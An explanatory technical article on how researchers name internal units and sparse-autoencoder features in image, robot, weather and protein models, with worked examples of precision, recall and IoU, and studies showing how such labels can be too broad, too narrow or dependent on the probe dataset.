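# Naming Internal Features in Vision, Robot, Weather and Biology Models: How Labels Mislead and How to Test Them

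## How a feature gets its name, and how a name can be wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can tell just from reading the weights how a trained network gets from a photograph to the label "beagle", or from this morning's weather to a forecast for tomorrow, so interpretability researchers try to find out. They often look inside the network for a part that responds to something a person can recognise, and give that part a name such as "lamp detector", "grasp", "tropical cyclone" or "binding site".

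People use these names to plan what to do next, so a wrong name probably leads to a wrong plan. An engineer who finds a "grasp" feature in a robot's control network may turn it up, hoping for a firmer grip. A biologist who sees a "binding site" feature become active on a protein that no laboratory has studied may take it as a hint about where to look.

In April 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about misleading names in programs in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", an essay in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, summarises one of the essay's targets, the "wishful mnemonic", a label that records what the programmer would like the code to do, whether or not the code does it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remark that a researcher who calls the main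 loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

Interpretability researchers start with something very like G0034, because the parts they study have numbers before they have names. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) had a feature numbered 3243 before they matched it with tropical cyclones. McDermott's programmer had at least written the loop and could reread it, but nobody wrote feature 3243, so the researchers had no such code to reread.

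### Units, activations and neurons that mix things up

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. A neuron is one position in such a list. The wider term *unit* covers any part of a network that yields one number per input, called the unit's *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts both single neurons and the channels of image networks as units. A channel applies one small filter at every position of a picture, producing a map of values that the researcher has to reduce to one number, for instance by taking the largest. A direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons, is also a unit.

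Many neurons are hard to name because each responds to several unrelated properties, such as cat faces and car bonnets. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that these *polysemantic* neurons occur in the image classifier InceptionV1 and become more common in its later layers. It proposes that they result from superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. This causes little interference because most properties are absent from any one input.

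That account may well be right for many neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is short of capacity. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they also appear in networks with spare capacity, and when the directions for different properties are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network.

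### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually name directions instead of neurons, and they usually find those directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, much simpler network. They record the activations of one layer of the original model over many inputs, then train the SAE, without labels, to rebuild each recorded list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The resulting units are called *features*.

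The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models has since spread to weather and robot models. It has two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of $d$ activations from the layer and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $x$ into $n$ numbers, one per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, a step introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). The $n$ columns of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions in the layer, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies the column of each feature that TopK kept by that feature's activation, then adds the results. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ between $x$ and the rebuilt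 list $\hat{x}$.

Suppose an image model has a layer of two neurons that responds to three things. A wheel moves the layer's activations along the direction (1, 0), fur moves them along (0, 1), and a lamp moves them along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is polysemantic because wheels and lamps both raise its activation. Suppose also that the SAE has learned exactly these three directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with an offset of zero and $k = 1$.

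A picture of a lamp gives $x = (3, 4)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets 3 for wheel, 4 for fur and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for lamp. TopK keeps only the largest value, 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs $x$ perfectly from one feature. A picture of a wheel gives $x = (3, 0)$. The encoder gets 3, 0 and 1.8, so TopK keeps the wheel feature. The features distinguish the two pictures even though the first neuron is 3 in both.

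A picture with a wheel at strength 3, fur at strength 4 and no lamp again gives the layer the values (3, 4), so the lamp feature activates at 5. The SAE relies on the assumption that few things are present at once. When that assumption fails, a feature can activate for something that isn't there.

The researcher also has to choose the layer, the number of features $n$ and the number $k$, all of which affect the resulting features. MacMillan and Ouellette's weather SAE has 4,096 features, of which 32 may be active at a time. For a robot model, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, used no more features than the layer had neurons, because larger dictionaries filled up with "dead" features that never activate. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features before they took countermeasures. Failing to find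 a clean feature for a concept proves little. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the layer, the dictionary size or the data may have been wrong.

### From a number to a word

To name a unit, a researcher runs the model on a collection of inputs, called a *probe dataset*, and records the unit's activation on each one. The inputs with the highest activations are the *top-activating examples*. A person or a program then describes what those examples have in common.

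A person may name a feature. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot control models, people inspected features by hand and labelled them with terms such as "approach", "grasp", "lift" and "carry". They used "uncertain" for a feature that was active but made no sense to them. The material people inspect differs by field. For a robot, it is a stretch of recorded movement, and Swann and colleagues call a feature interpretable when the timing of its activation consistently matches a recognisable event or visual state.

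A fixed word list can replace the person if someone has already marked where each word applies in the probe dataset. A program then tries every word on every unit and keeps the best fit. An expert database, such as a catalogue of storms or protein sites, does the same job with a specialist vocabulary. The fourth option is another AI model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) examines a procedure for language models in which an "explainer" model receives a handful of sentences that strongly activate the feature and writes a description.

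Many units never get a name. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tried to name SAE features by object category using 500 images, and in every setting more than 90% of the sampled features went unnamed. The tidy examples in figures are therefore likely to be a small selection.

What remains is to score the fit, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise doing so on inputs other than those that suggested the name. The simplest approach treats the unit as a detector of the concept. Choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate it and $C$ the set of inputs that show the named concept. Then:

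$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Precision is the share of activating inputs that show the concept. Recall is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do either. Candidate names for a unit always rank in the same order under F1 and IoU, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

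Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat.

| Name tried | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first two columns are swapped in the original because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a predictor of the unit, which reverses the meanings of precision and recall. Gao and colleagues do the same.

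The top-activating examples can only test a label's precision, and only at high activations. All three pictures that activate this unit show animals, so a person who saw only those three could reasonably label it "animal".

### Three claims in one name

Someone who calls a unit in a robot's control network "grasp" may mean that the unit activates when the robot grasps, that raising its activation makes the robot grasp, or that the network normally relies on it to carry out grasps. Philosophers and neuroscientists have drawn much the same distinctions for brains. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, separate correlation with a content, a characteristic effect on behaviour, and the purpose which that behaviour serves.

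Precision, recall and similar metrics test only the first claim, and even then they don't rule out a *rival name*, another description that fits the same observations but predicts something different elsewhere. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. One could say that such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, and correlation alone supports all three descriptions.

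Testing the second claim requires an intervention. *Steering* means raising or lowering a unit's activation while the model runs and watching the output. What a unit does can be very different from what it responds to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a language-model feature that activates on sentences about business and finance; when they amplified it, the text turned to war. No one would have guessed either result from the other, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

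They also measured how often this matters. A judge model saw a feature's description and three sets of generated text, only one of them written with that feature amplified, and had to pick the matching set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in the language model Gemma-2, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions drawn from top-activating examples, the standard method, and 56.5% of the time with descriptions drawn from the words that the feature makes the model more likely to output.

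The evidence for the third claim is thinner. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) separates naming a feature from testing whether the model uses it, and tests use by fixing the feature at a large value while the model runs. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary operation, in which the feature may never come near such a value. *Ablation*, which sets the unit to zero on normal inputs to see what the model loses, tests ordinary operation more directly. However, it can miss the unit's role, because other units may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

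### Ways for a name to be wrong

A name is too broad when it covers cases in which the unit doesn't activate. Suppose a unit in an image classifier activates for birds in flight but never for birds on a branch. Its top-activating examples are all birds, so someone calls it "bird". As a bird detector, the unit has perfect precision but poor recall, because it misses the birds on branches. Gao and colleagues cite a real case from a language model, where a unit activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" got a high score. SAEs can produce this fault by themselves. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) lists "feature absorption" among the reasons a label may hold only locally. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover, typically because a more specific feature activates instead.

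The opposite fault is a name that is too narrow, where the unit also responds to things outside the concept. A unit called "traffic light" might activate for any small bright disc on a dark background, such as a rear lamp or a shirt button. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how often this happens for one very simple concept, words beginning with a given letter, in 36 language-model SAEs. Only 5% of the 936 pairings of SAE and letter had a feature that closely matched the concept. In 55%, the feature responded to nearly all of the letter's words (median recall 0.97) but to 2.7 times as many words as it should have. By the formulas above, a feature with those two values would have a precision of about 0.36. Most of the extra words had the letter near the start instead of at it; the feature for *b* also responded to "getBean" and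 "listBox".

Sometimes a unit responds to something that appears alongside the thing it is named after. Suppose every sled dog in the probe photographs stands on snow, and a unit that responds to snow gets the name "sled dog". If the photographs contain no other snow, scoring the name against them won't reveal the mistake. Testing the unit on a photograph of an empty snowfield or a sled dog on grass would.

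A unit may also reflect how the network is built. For example, a model that cuts each image into square tiles might have a unit that is always active on the bottom right tile, whatever the tile contains. If the probe photographs come from an agency that prints its logo in that corner, the unit will seem to detect logos. Shifting the pictures sideways would expose the error, because the logo would move and the unit would stay active on the same tile. MacMillan and Ouellette found similar features in the weather model GraphCast, locked to its internal grid and often unrelated to the weather. They also ran an *untrained-model control*, repeating the SAE procedure on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Daily and seasonal rhythms appeared there too, because they come from the atmospheric data, so a seasonal rhythm alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything about seasons.

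A name can be far too broad when a feature corresponds to memorised training examples. Suppose a robot unit activates only during one recorded demonstration, and its near copies, in one particular kitchen. Its top-activating examples all show a drawer opening, so it is named "open drawer", but it stays at zero when the robot faces a different drawer. Swann and colleagues judged the large majority of the features they extracted to be memorised sequences from specific demonstrations.

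Finally, a name can accurately describe when a unit activates even if the unit has no effect on the model's predictions. For example, a unit in a protein model might activate at the positions where proteins bind zinc, with precision and recall both near 1, yet neither ablating nor steering it would change any prediction. Baker, Lange and colleagues allow for this case, in which a state carries relevant information in an easily readable form but the model doesn't use it. The unit's name would then mislead readers about how the model works.

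### When the model has no words of its own

All of these faults occur in language models, which are the source of several of the best measurements. Models of images, movement, weather and molecules add further difficulties. In a language model, a researcher can multiply a feature by the matrix that produces the output words and see which words the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this as a second check on a name, and it takes little compute. A weather model outputs fields of wind, temperature and pressure instead of words, so a person has to look at a changed field and decide what to call the change.

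The vocabulary comes from outside the model and has gaps. If a unit responds to something missing from the word list or database, the procedure will return the nearest entry or nothing.

In some sciences, specialists disagree about the concepts used to label features. MacMillan and Ouellette observe that concepts in language are at least described in language, whereas specialists in fluid flow do not agree on what makes a structure in a fluid coherent. Some definitions depend on which parcels of fluid travel together, others on how far a pattern compresses the description of the flow, and others on how predictable the pattern is. The boundary of the same swirl could differ under each definition. The same feature might then score well under one definition and badly under another, and a low F1 score would not show whether the feature or the chosen boundary was at fault.

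Two kinds of model have "language" in their names and still face these problems. Protein language models use training methods borrowed from text models, but they read sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, not human language. Vision-language-action models, the kind of robot policy (control program) that Swann and colleagues studied, take instructions in words along with camera images. Their outputs are movements, so a name for what a feature does must still come from an observer. Because these models also read words, a feature called "bowl" may respond to the bowl on the table or to the word "bowl" in the command. If the two always occur together in the recordings, an observer cannot tell which from the feature's activations.

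## "Object detectors" inside image classifiers

A scene-classification network is trained on photographs labelled "bedroom" or "art gallery", but without labels for the beds and paintings in them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that such a network still contains many units that detect objects. They had some reason to expect this, because when they removed regions from photographs for as long as the network still recognised the scene, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

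Zhou and colleagues compared two networks that shared the design of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The scene network learned from 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, and the object network from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. They ran 200,000 photographs through each network and kept the ones that activated each unit most. They then covered a small patch of each of these photographs, at about 5,000 positions in turn, to see where this changed the unit's activation most, and used the result to cut out the region the unit responded to.

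Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at the 60 strongest cut-outs for each unit and described their common theme in their own words. They also marked the images that didn't fit the theme and classified it on a scale from simple colours to whole scenes. As a check, the set included three images that did not activate the unit, which workers had to reject before they could submit their answers. The unit's precision was the share of images that the worker had not marked as failing to fit the theme.

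Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list units named "legs" (which scored 96%), "ocean" (93%), "lamps" (84%), "pool table" (70%) and "dinner table" (60%). The published statistics used a cut-off of 75%, which excludes the "pool table" and "dinner table" units.

The slides list 151 object units among the 256 in the scene network's last convolutional layer, compared with 59 of 256 in the object network. The paper reports that 115 of the scene network's units do not detect objects, which would leave 141. By either count, the scene network had more than twice as many object units, although it never saw an object label. Some of its object units probably fell below the cut-off, because only about 60% of the units in each layer passed it, and those included units named for textures, parts and scenes.

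The units also tended to detect objects useful for recognizing scenes. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

Still, the same worker chose each label and scored it, using only the unit's 60 top-ranked images. Zhou and colleagues also checked units on 8,220 fully annotated photographs and found that many picked out their objects well, but this check did not determine the labels or their percentages. Their results suggest that labels chosen this way can miss detail. Six units detect lamps, but each detects a particular type, so "lamp" is too broad a name for any one of them.

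### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose a probe dataset has 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a lamp. A "shade unit" activates for 250 of these, all showing lit lamps with fabric shades, and stays at zero for the other 750. It also activates, more weakly, for 150 photographs of sunlit curtains. A "lamp unit" activates for all 1,000 lamp photographs and nothing else. By chance, the same 100 lamp photographs produce the highest activations in both units.

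| | Shade unit | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the 100 strongest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision among all activating photographs | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The 100 strongest photographs are the same for both units, so a researcher can't tell the units apart by studying them more closely. The 750 lamps that don't activate the shade unit at all are missing from this top 100, and the curtains activate it too weakly to be included. To measure recall, the researcher has to start from a collection of lamp photographs instead.

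Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activate unit 1199 in layer fc6, 59 show monarch butterflies, so the unit counts as a monarch detector under the 75% rule. The collection has 1,241 monarch photographs in total, and the other 1,182 rank lower, 72 of them with zero activation. Unlike the shade unit, unit 1199 activates for most examples of its object, but it also activates for more than 100,000 other photographs, so about 99% of the photographs that activate it show something else.

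Weak activations are more than noise in ResNet-50, a later ImageNet classifier, where they account for most of a unit's effect on the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) ablated each unit in turn and measured the change in accuracy and error on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. Strong activations still matter more per photograph, since 100 photographs are only 0.2% of the set.

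Photographs that activate a neuron less strongly may also show something different from the top ones. In ResNet-50's last block, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A name based only on the photographs that activate it most would leave out the dog-like animals.

### Measures that disagree

Earlier researchers had used different measures of selectivity and reached different conclusions, so Gale and colleagues applied several measures to the same units. In the definitions below, a class is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

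| Measure | Definition | Unit fc6.1199, for monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Largest share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean activation for the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ the mean for everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1 at the best threshold, where specificity is the share of other images below the threshold | 0.82 |
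| Recall at the top-60 threshold | Share of the class among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class with higher activations than every image outside it | At most 0.08 |
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class has a higher activation than every other image | No |

CCMAS misleads most easily, because it compares averages and most images leave most units at zero. A unit activated by only one photograph gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for the rest scores only 0.06, even if all the photographs that activate it most strongly belong to that class. Unit 31 in layer fc7 had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, yet only 11 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly belonged to the class it was scored on. In that layer, 1,487 units scored above 0.9 on CCMAS, but only 14 did on precision.

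High precision can mislead too. Unit 255 in layer fc7 had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90, but its recall at perfect precision was 0.08, meaning that only 8% of the monarch photographs activated it more strongly than every photograph of something else. No other unit that Gale and colleagues measured had a higher recall at perfect precision.

The false-alarm figures depend on the collection as well as the unit. The unit can have an informedness of 0.82 and still produce so many false alarms because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. For example, a threshold that passes 90% of the monarchs and 8% of everything else has an informedness of 0.82. It would pass about 1,100 monarchs and 57,600 other photographs, so 98% of the photographs that pass would not show a monarch. With equal numbers of monarchs and other photographs, the figure would be about 8%.

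No unit met the localist standard. Some of the same researchers had earlier found units that did, in small recurrent networks that modelled human short-term memory. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time. One such unit responded more strongly to every word with a "j" than to any word without one. These units appeared only when the network had to recall several words together, perhaps because overlapping patterns for different words would have blended. Gale and colleagues concluded that nothing in AlexNet came remotely close to this selectivity, though they said the difference in network size might be the reason.

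They also looked at two later classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, in which a method called Network Dissection had labelled units as bus detectors. The test set had 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. For the top-rated bus unit in each of three trained networks, the share of buses among the images that activated it most strongly was 0.00, 0.27 and 0.53. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because each ImageNet photograph has a single label, so a photograph of a traffic light with a bus behind it may count as a false alarm.

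### Images made to excite a unit

A researcher can also synthesise an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, instead of searching a collection for one. A program starts from an arbitrary image, computes which small changes would raise the activation, makes them and repeats. Gale and colleagues used a version that adjusts the input of an image generator, which keeps the results fairly realistic. They made 100 images per unit and showed them as a grid to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

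| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matched the unit's strongest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The output units, which have one class each by design, show that the method can work. In the hidden layers, the method rarely produced anything that people agreed on, and when it did, the name usually didn't match the strongest photograph. For unit 183 in conv5, everyone saw dogs, and the strongest photograph was a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". However, the instructions ruled out colours, shapes and textures, so a unit that clearly responds to stripes would count as a failure, and the 34.1% is based on only about 11 units.

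Even a recognisable synthesised image may be a poor guide to how a network processes real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for the output units of an unmodified image classifier, Inception-V1, and compared the activations they produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. If a synthetic cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as cat photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic cat therefore activates the "cat" output largely through different hidden units, which makes it weak evidence about how the network processes real cats. In a separate demonstration,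 the researchers altered networks so that the synthesised images showed whatever they chose, while classification of real photographs barely changed.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and exactly which inputs produce them, does not guarantee being able to predict whether a new input's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. Two units can agree at both extremes and differ everywhere else, much as the shade unit and the lamp unit agree on their 100 strongest photographs. The proof covers neural networks in general, and many real units may well be more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to suggest ideas about a unit, not to confirm them.

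### How much "detector" has to mean

Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. They suggest a fairly relaxed standard: at some threshold, the unit should catch more than half of the named objects, and these should outnumber everything else it catches. Unit fc6.1199 meets each condition at a different threshold. When only the 60 strongest images pass, nearly all of them are monarchs, but most monarchs are missed. At the threshold with the highest informedness, most monarchs pass, but so do far more images of other things.

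A unit like that can still be very useful to the network, which combines thousands of units. If a photograph passes the threshold that lets through 90% of monarchs and 8% of other photographs, its odds of being a monarch rise about 11-fold, from 1 in 580 to roughly 1 in 50. If three units of this quality made independent errors, a photograph that passed all three thresholds would more likely than not be a monarch. Real units share many of their errors, so the network would need more than three, but AlexNet has 4,096 units in that layer.

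There is some direct evidence that selective units are useful. Gale and colleagues cite a later ablation study by Zhou and others, which found that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching class more than of other classes. They also cite Morcos and colleagues, who found that units with high CCMAS were not especially important to their networks' performance. That result may be partly due to how CCMAS behaves as a measure.

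The loose use of "detector" is harmless for some purposes but not others. It is fair to say that fc6.1199 provides evidence for monarchs, but someone who used the unit to count butterflies in a photo archive would get a wildly wrong count.

### Are sparse-autoencoder features cleaner?

Those results describe neurons and channels in networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Recent studies of SAE features mostly use newer models, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

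SAE features score much higher than neurons on one measure of how focused a unit is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) scored each unit in CLIP by how similar its activating images are to one another, as judged by DINOv2, with stronger activations weighted more heavily. The best neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the neurons. When people judged which of two units had the more focused set of top-activating images, their choice matched the score 79% of the time.

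Part of that gap probably comes from sparsity itself. If a neuron's activation is never exactly zero, every image in the collection carries some weight in its score, while most images have no effect on a sparse feature's score. The score also depends on the model used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares several of these models and finds that the average similarity between images differs from one to another. Most importantly, the score does not measure recall, so a feature that activated for only one kind of lamp would score higher than one that activated for every kind.

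F1 does include recall, and some features score well on that too. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that one type of SAE trained on DINOv2 had features with a perfect F1 of 1 for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps. No unit in AlexNet came close. But the test was much easier, because the images came from only ten classes, which were equally common and easy to tell apart. A unit that responds to 90% of the images in its class and 8% of all others would have a precision of about 0.56 there, compared with 0.02 for monarchs in Gale and colleagues' collection.

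Single features are often inadequate detectors of finer concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features in CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had marked in photographs. They first looked for the single feature with the best F1 for each attribute. They then built small groups, starting with the feature that best fit the attribute and repeatedly adding the one that best fit the images not yet covered, until F1 stopped rising. A group counts as active if any member is. Groups consistently beat single features, which suggests that one feature often covers only part of a concept, as each of the six lamp units did in 2014. Grouping can raise recall, but it keeps every member's false alarms.

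Some of the remaining errors may come from the SAE rather than the model. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known directions so they could compare an SAE's features with the true ones. In an easy setting, a standard SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly (average similarity 0.98), but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Recalculating the activations separately for each input, with the same directions, raised the correlation to 0.98. A feature can therefore have the right direction and still activate for the wrong images. Choi and colleagues also note that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn substantially different features from the same data, so a clean "lamp" feature in one may have no counterpart in the other.

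These measurements suggest that features respond to a much narrower range of things than neurons do, so false alarms are probably less of a problem than they were. Recall has improved less, and SAEs may even lower it by splitting concepts into pieces. People still choose names in much the same way. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses SAE features to look for biases in image datasets, interprets each feature from its top-activating images, which would look the same for a feature that responds to all lamps and one that responds only to lit lamps with fabric shades.

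## One unit, different names: the effect of the test images and the word list

A unit's name depends on the unit itself, the images the researcher ran through the network, and the words available as names. Two people can therefore give the same unit different names without either making a mistake.

### How Network Dissection picks a name

Network Dissection, which David Bau and others introduced in 2017, was the first automatic method for naming single units in image networks. It needs photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object, part, material, texture or colour. The usual collection, Broden, has about 63,000 images and nearly 1,200 words. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, break the procedure into three steps:

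1. The unit is a channel, so it produces a map of values for each image. Pool the values from all the images and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image $x$ and mark every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels form the mask $M(x)$.
3. For each word $c$, compare the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled with that word, and add up the overlap over the whole collection:

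$$\text{IoU}(c) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The word with the largest IoU becomes the unit's name. IoU is the same score as before, except that it counts pixels instead of images. The unit stays unnamed if no word scores above 0.04, a cut-off that Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) give in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*.

The mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, which limits how high a word can score and makes a cut-off of 0.04 stricter than it sounds. If "wall" fills 10% of a fully labelled collection, a mask that lies entirely on walls gets an IoU of just 0.05. A word that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, can't reach 0.04. The choice of photographs therefore favours some words regardless of what the unit responds to.

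### The same units named with two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of test dataset matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 network trained to classify scenes, using two parts of Broden: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both runs produced a name for 123 units.

| Unit | Name with ADE20k | Name with Pascal | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
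|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The published version of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports that 60 of the 123 units got very different names, while the appendix to its 2022 preprint gives 69. Either count is about half. The appendix lists both names for every unit. Seven units are named "pool table" with ADE20k but get seven different names with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV.

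A unit with a high IoU could still get a different label from another image collection. Unit 446 has the third-highest IoU in the ADE20k list, but its label was "pool table" with ADE20k and "TV" with Pascal. The two units above it were labeled "car" with both collections.

Polysemantic units, for which both names could be right, are an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both names for each of the 69 units, and only 7 units passed the 0.04 cut-off for both. This doesn't rule out polysemantic units, because the mask keeps only the top 0.5% of values and would miss a weaker response to a second thing.

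The more likely cause is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Scenes of the same type also look different. A Pascal bedroom image tends to be a close view of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while an ADE20k bedroom image shows the whole room.

The problem also appears when researchers start from a word and look for a matching direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 words in each of two image collections. They used TCAV, which finds the direction in a layer that best separates images showing a concept from images without it. On average, the resulting directions ranked an image with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. But the two directions for the same word had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For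 "rock" it was slightly below zero. The "rock" direction therefore depends on the images used to find it and isn't a fixed property of the network. The two "rock" directions may still detect the same thing, because several directions can separate the same images about equally well.

### An invented example: slats

Suppose a unit responds to evenly spaced horizontal slats, whatever they are part of. A researcher runs Network Dissection on it with indoor photographs and then with outdoor ones. The unit's mask covers 500,000 pixels in each collection.

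| Photographs | Word | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | blind | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.18 |
| Indoor | shelf | 1,500,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Outdoor | fence | 900,000 | 200,000 | 0.17 |
| Outdoor | bench | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.13 |

The unit gets the label "blind" on indoor images and "fence" on outdoor ones, and both labels easily pass the cut-off. Both are too broad, because the unit doesn't respond to roller blinds or fences with upright pickets, and also too narrow, because it responds to shelves and benches.

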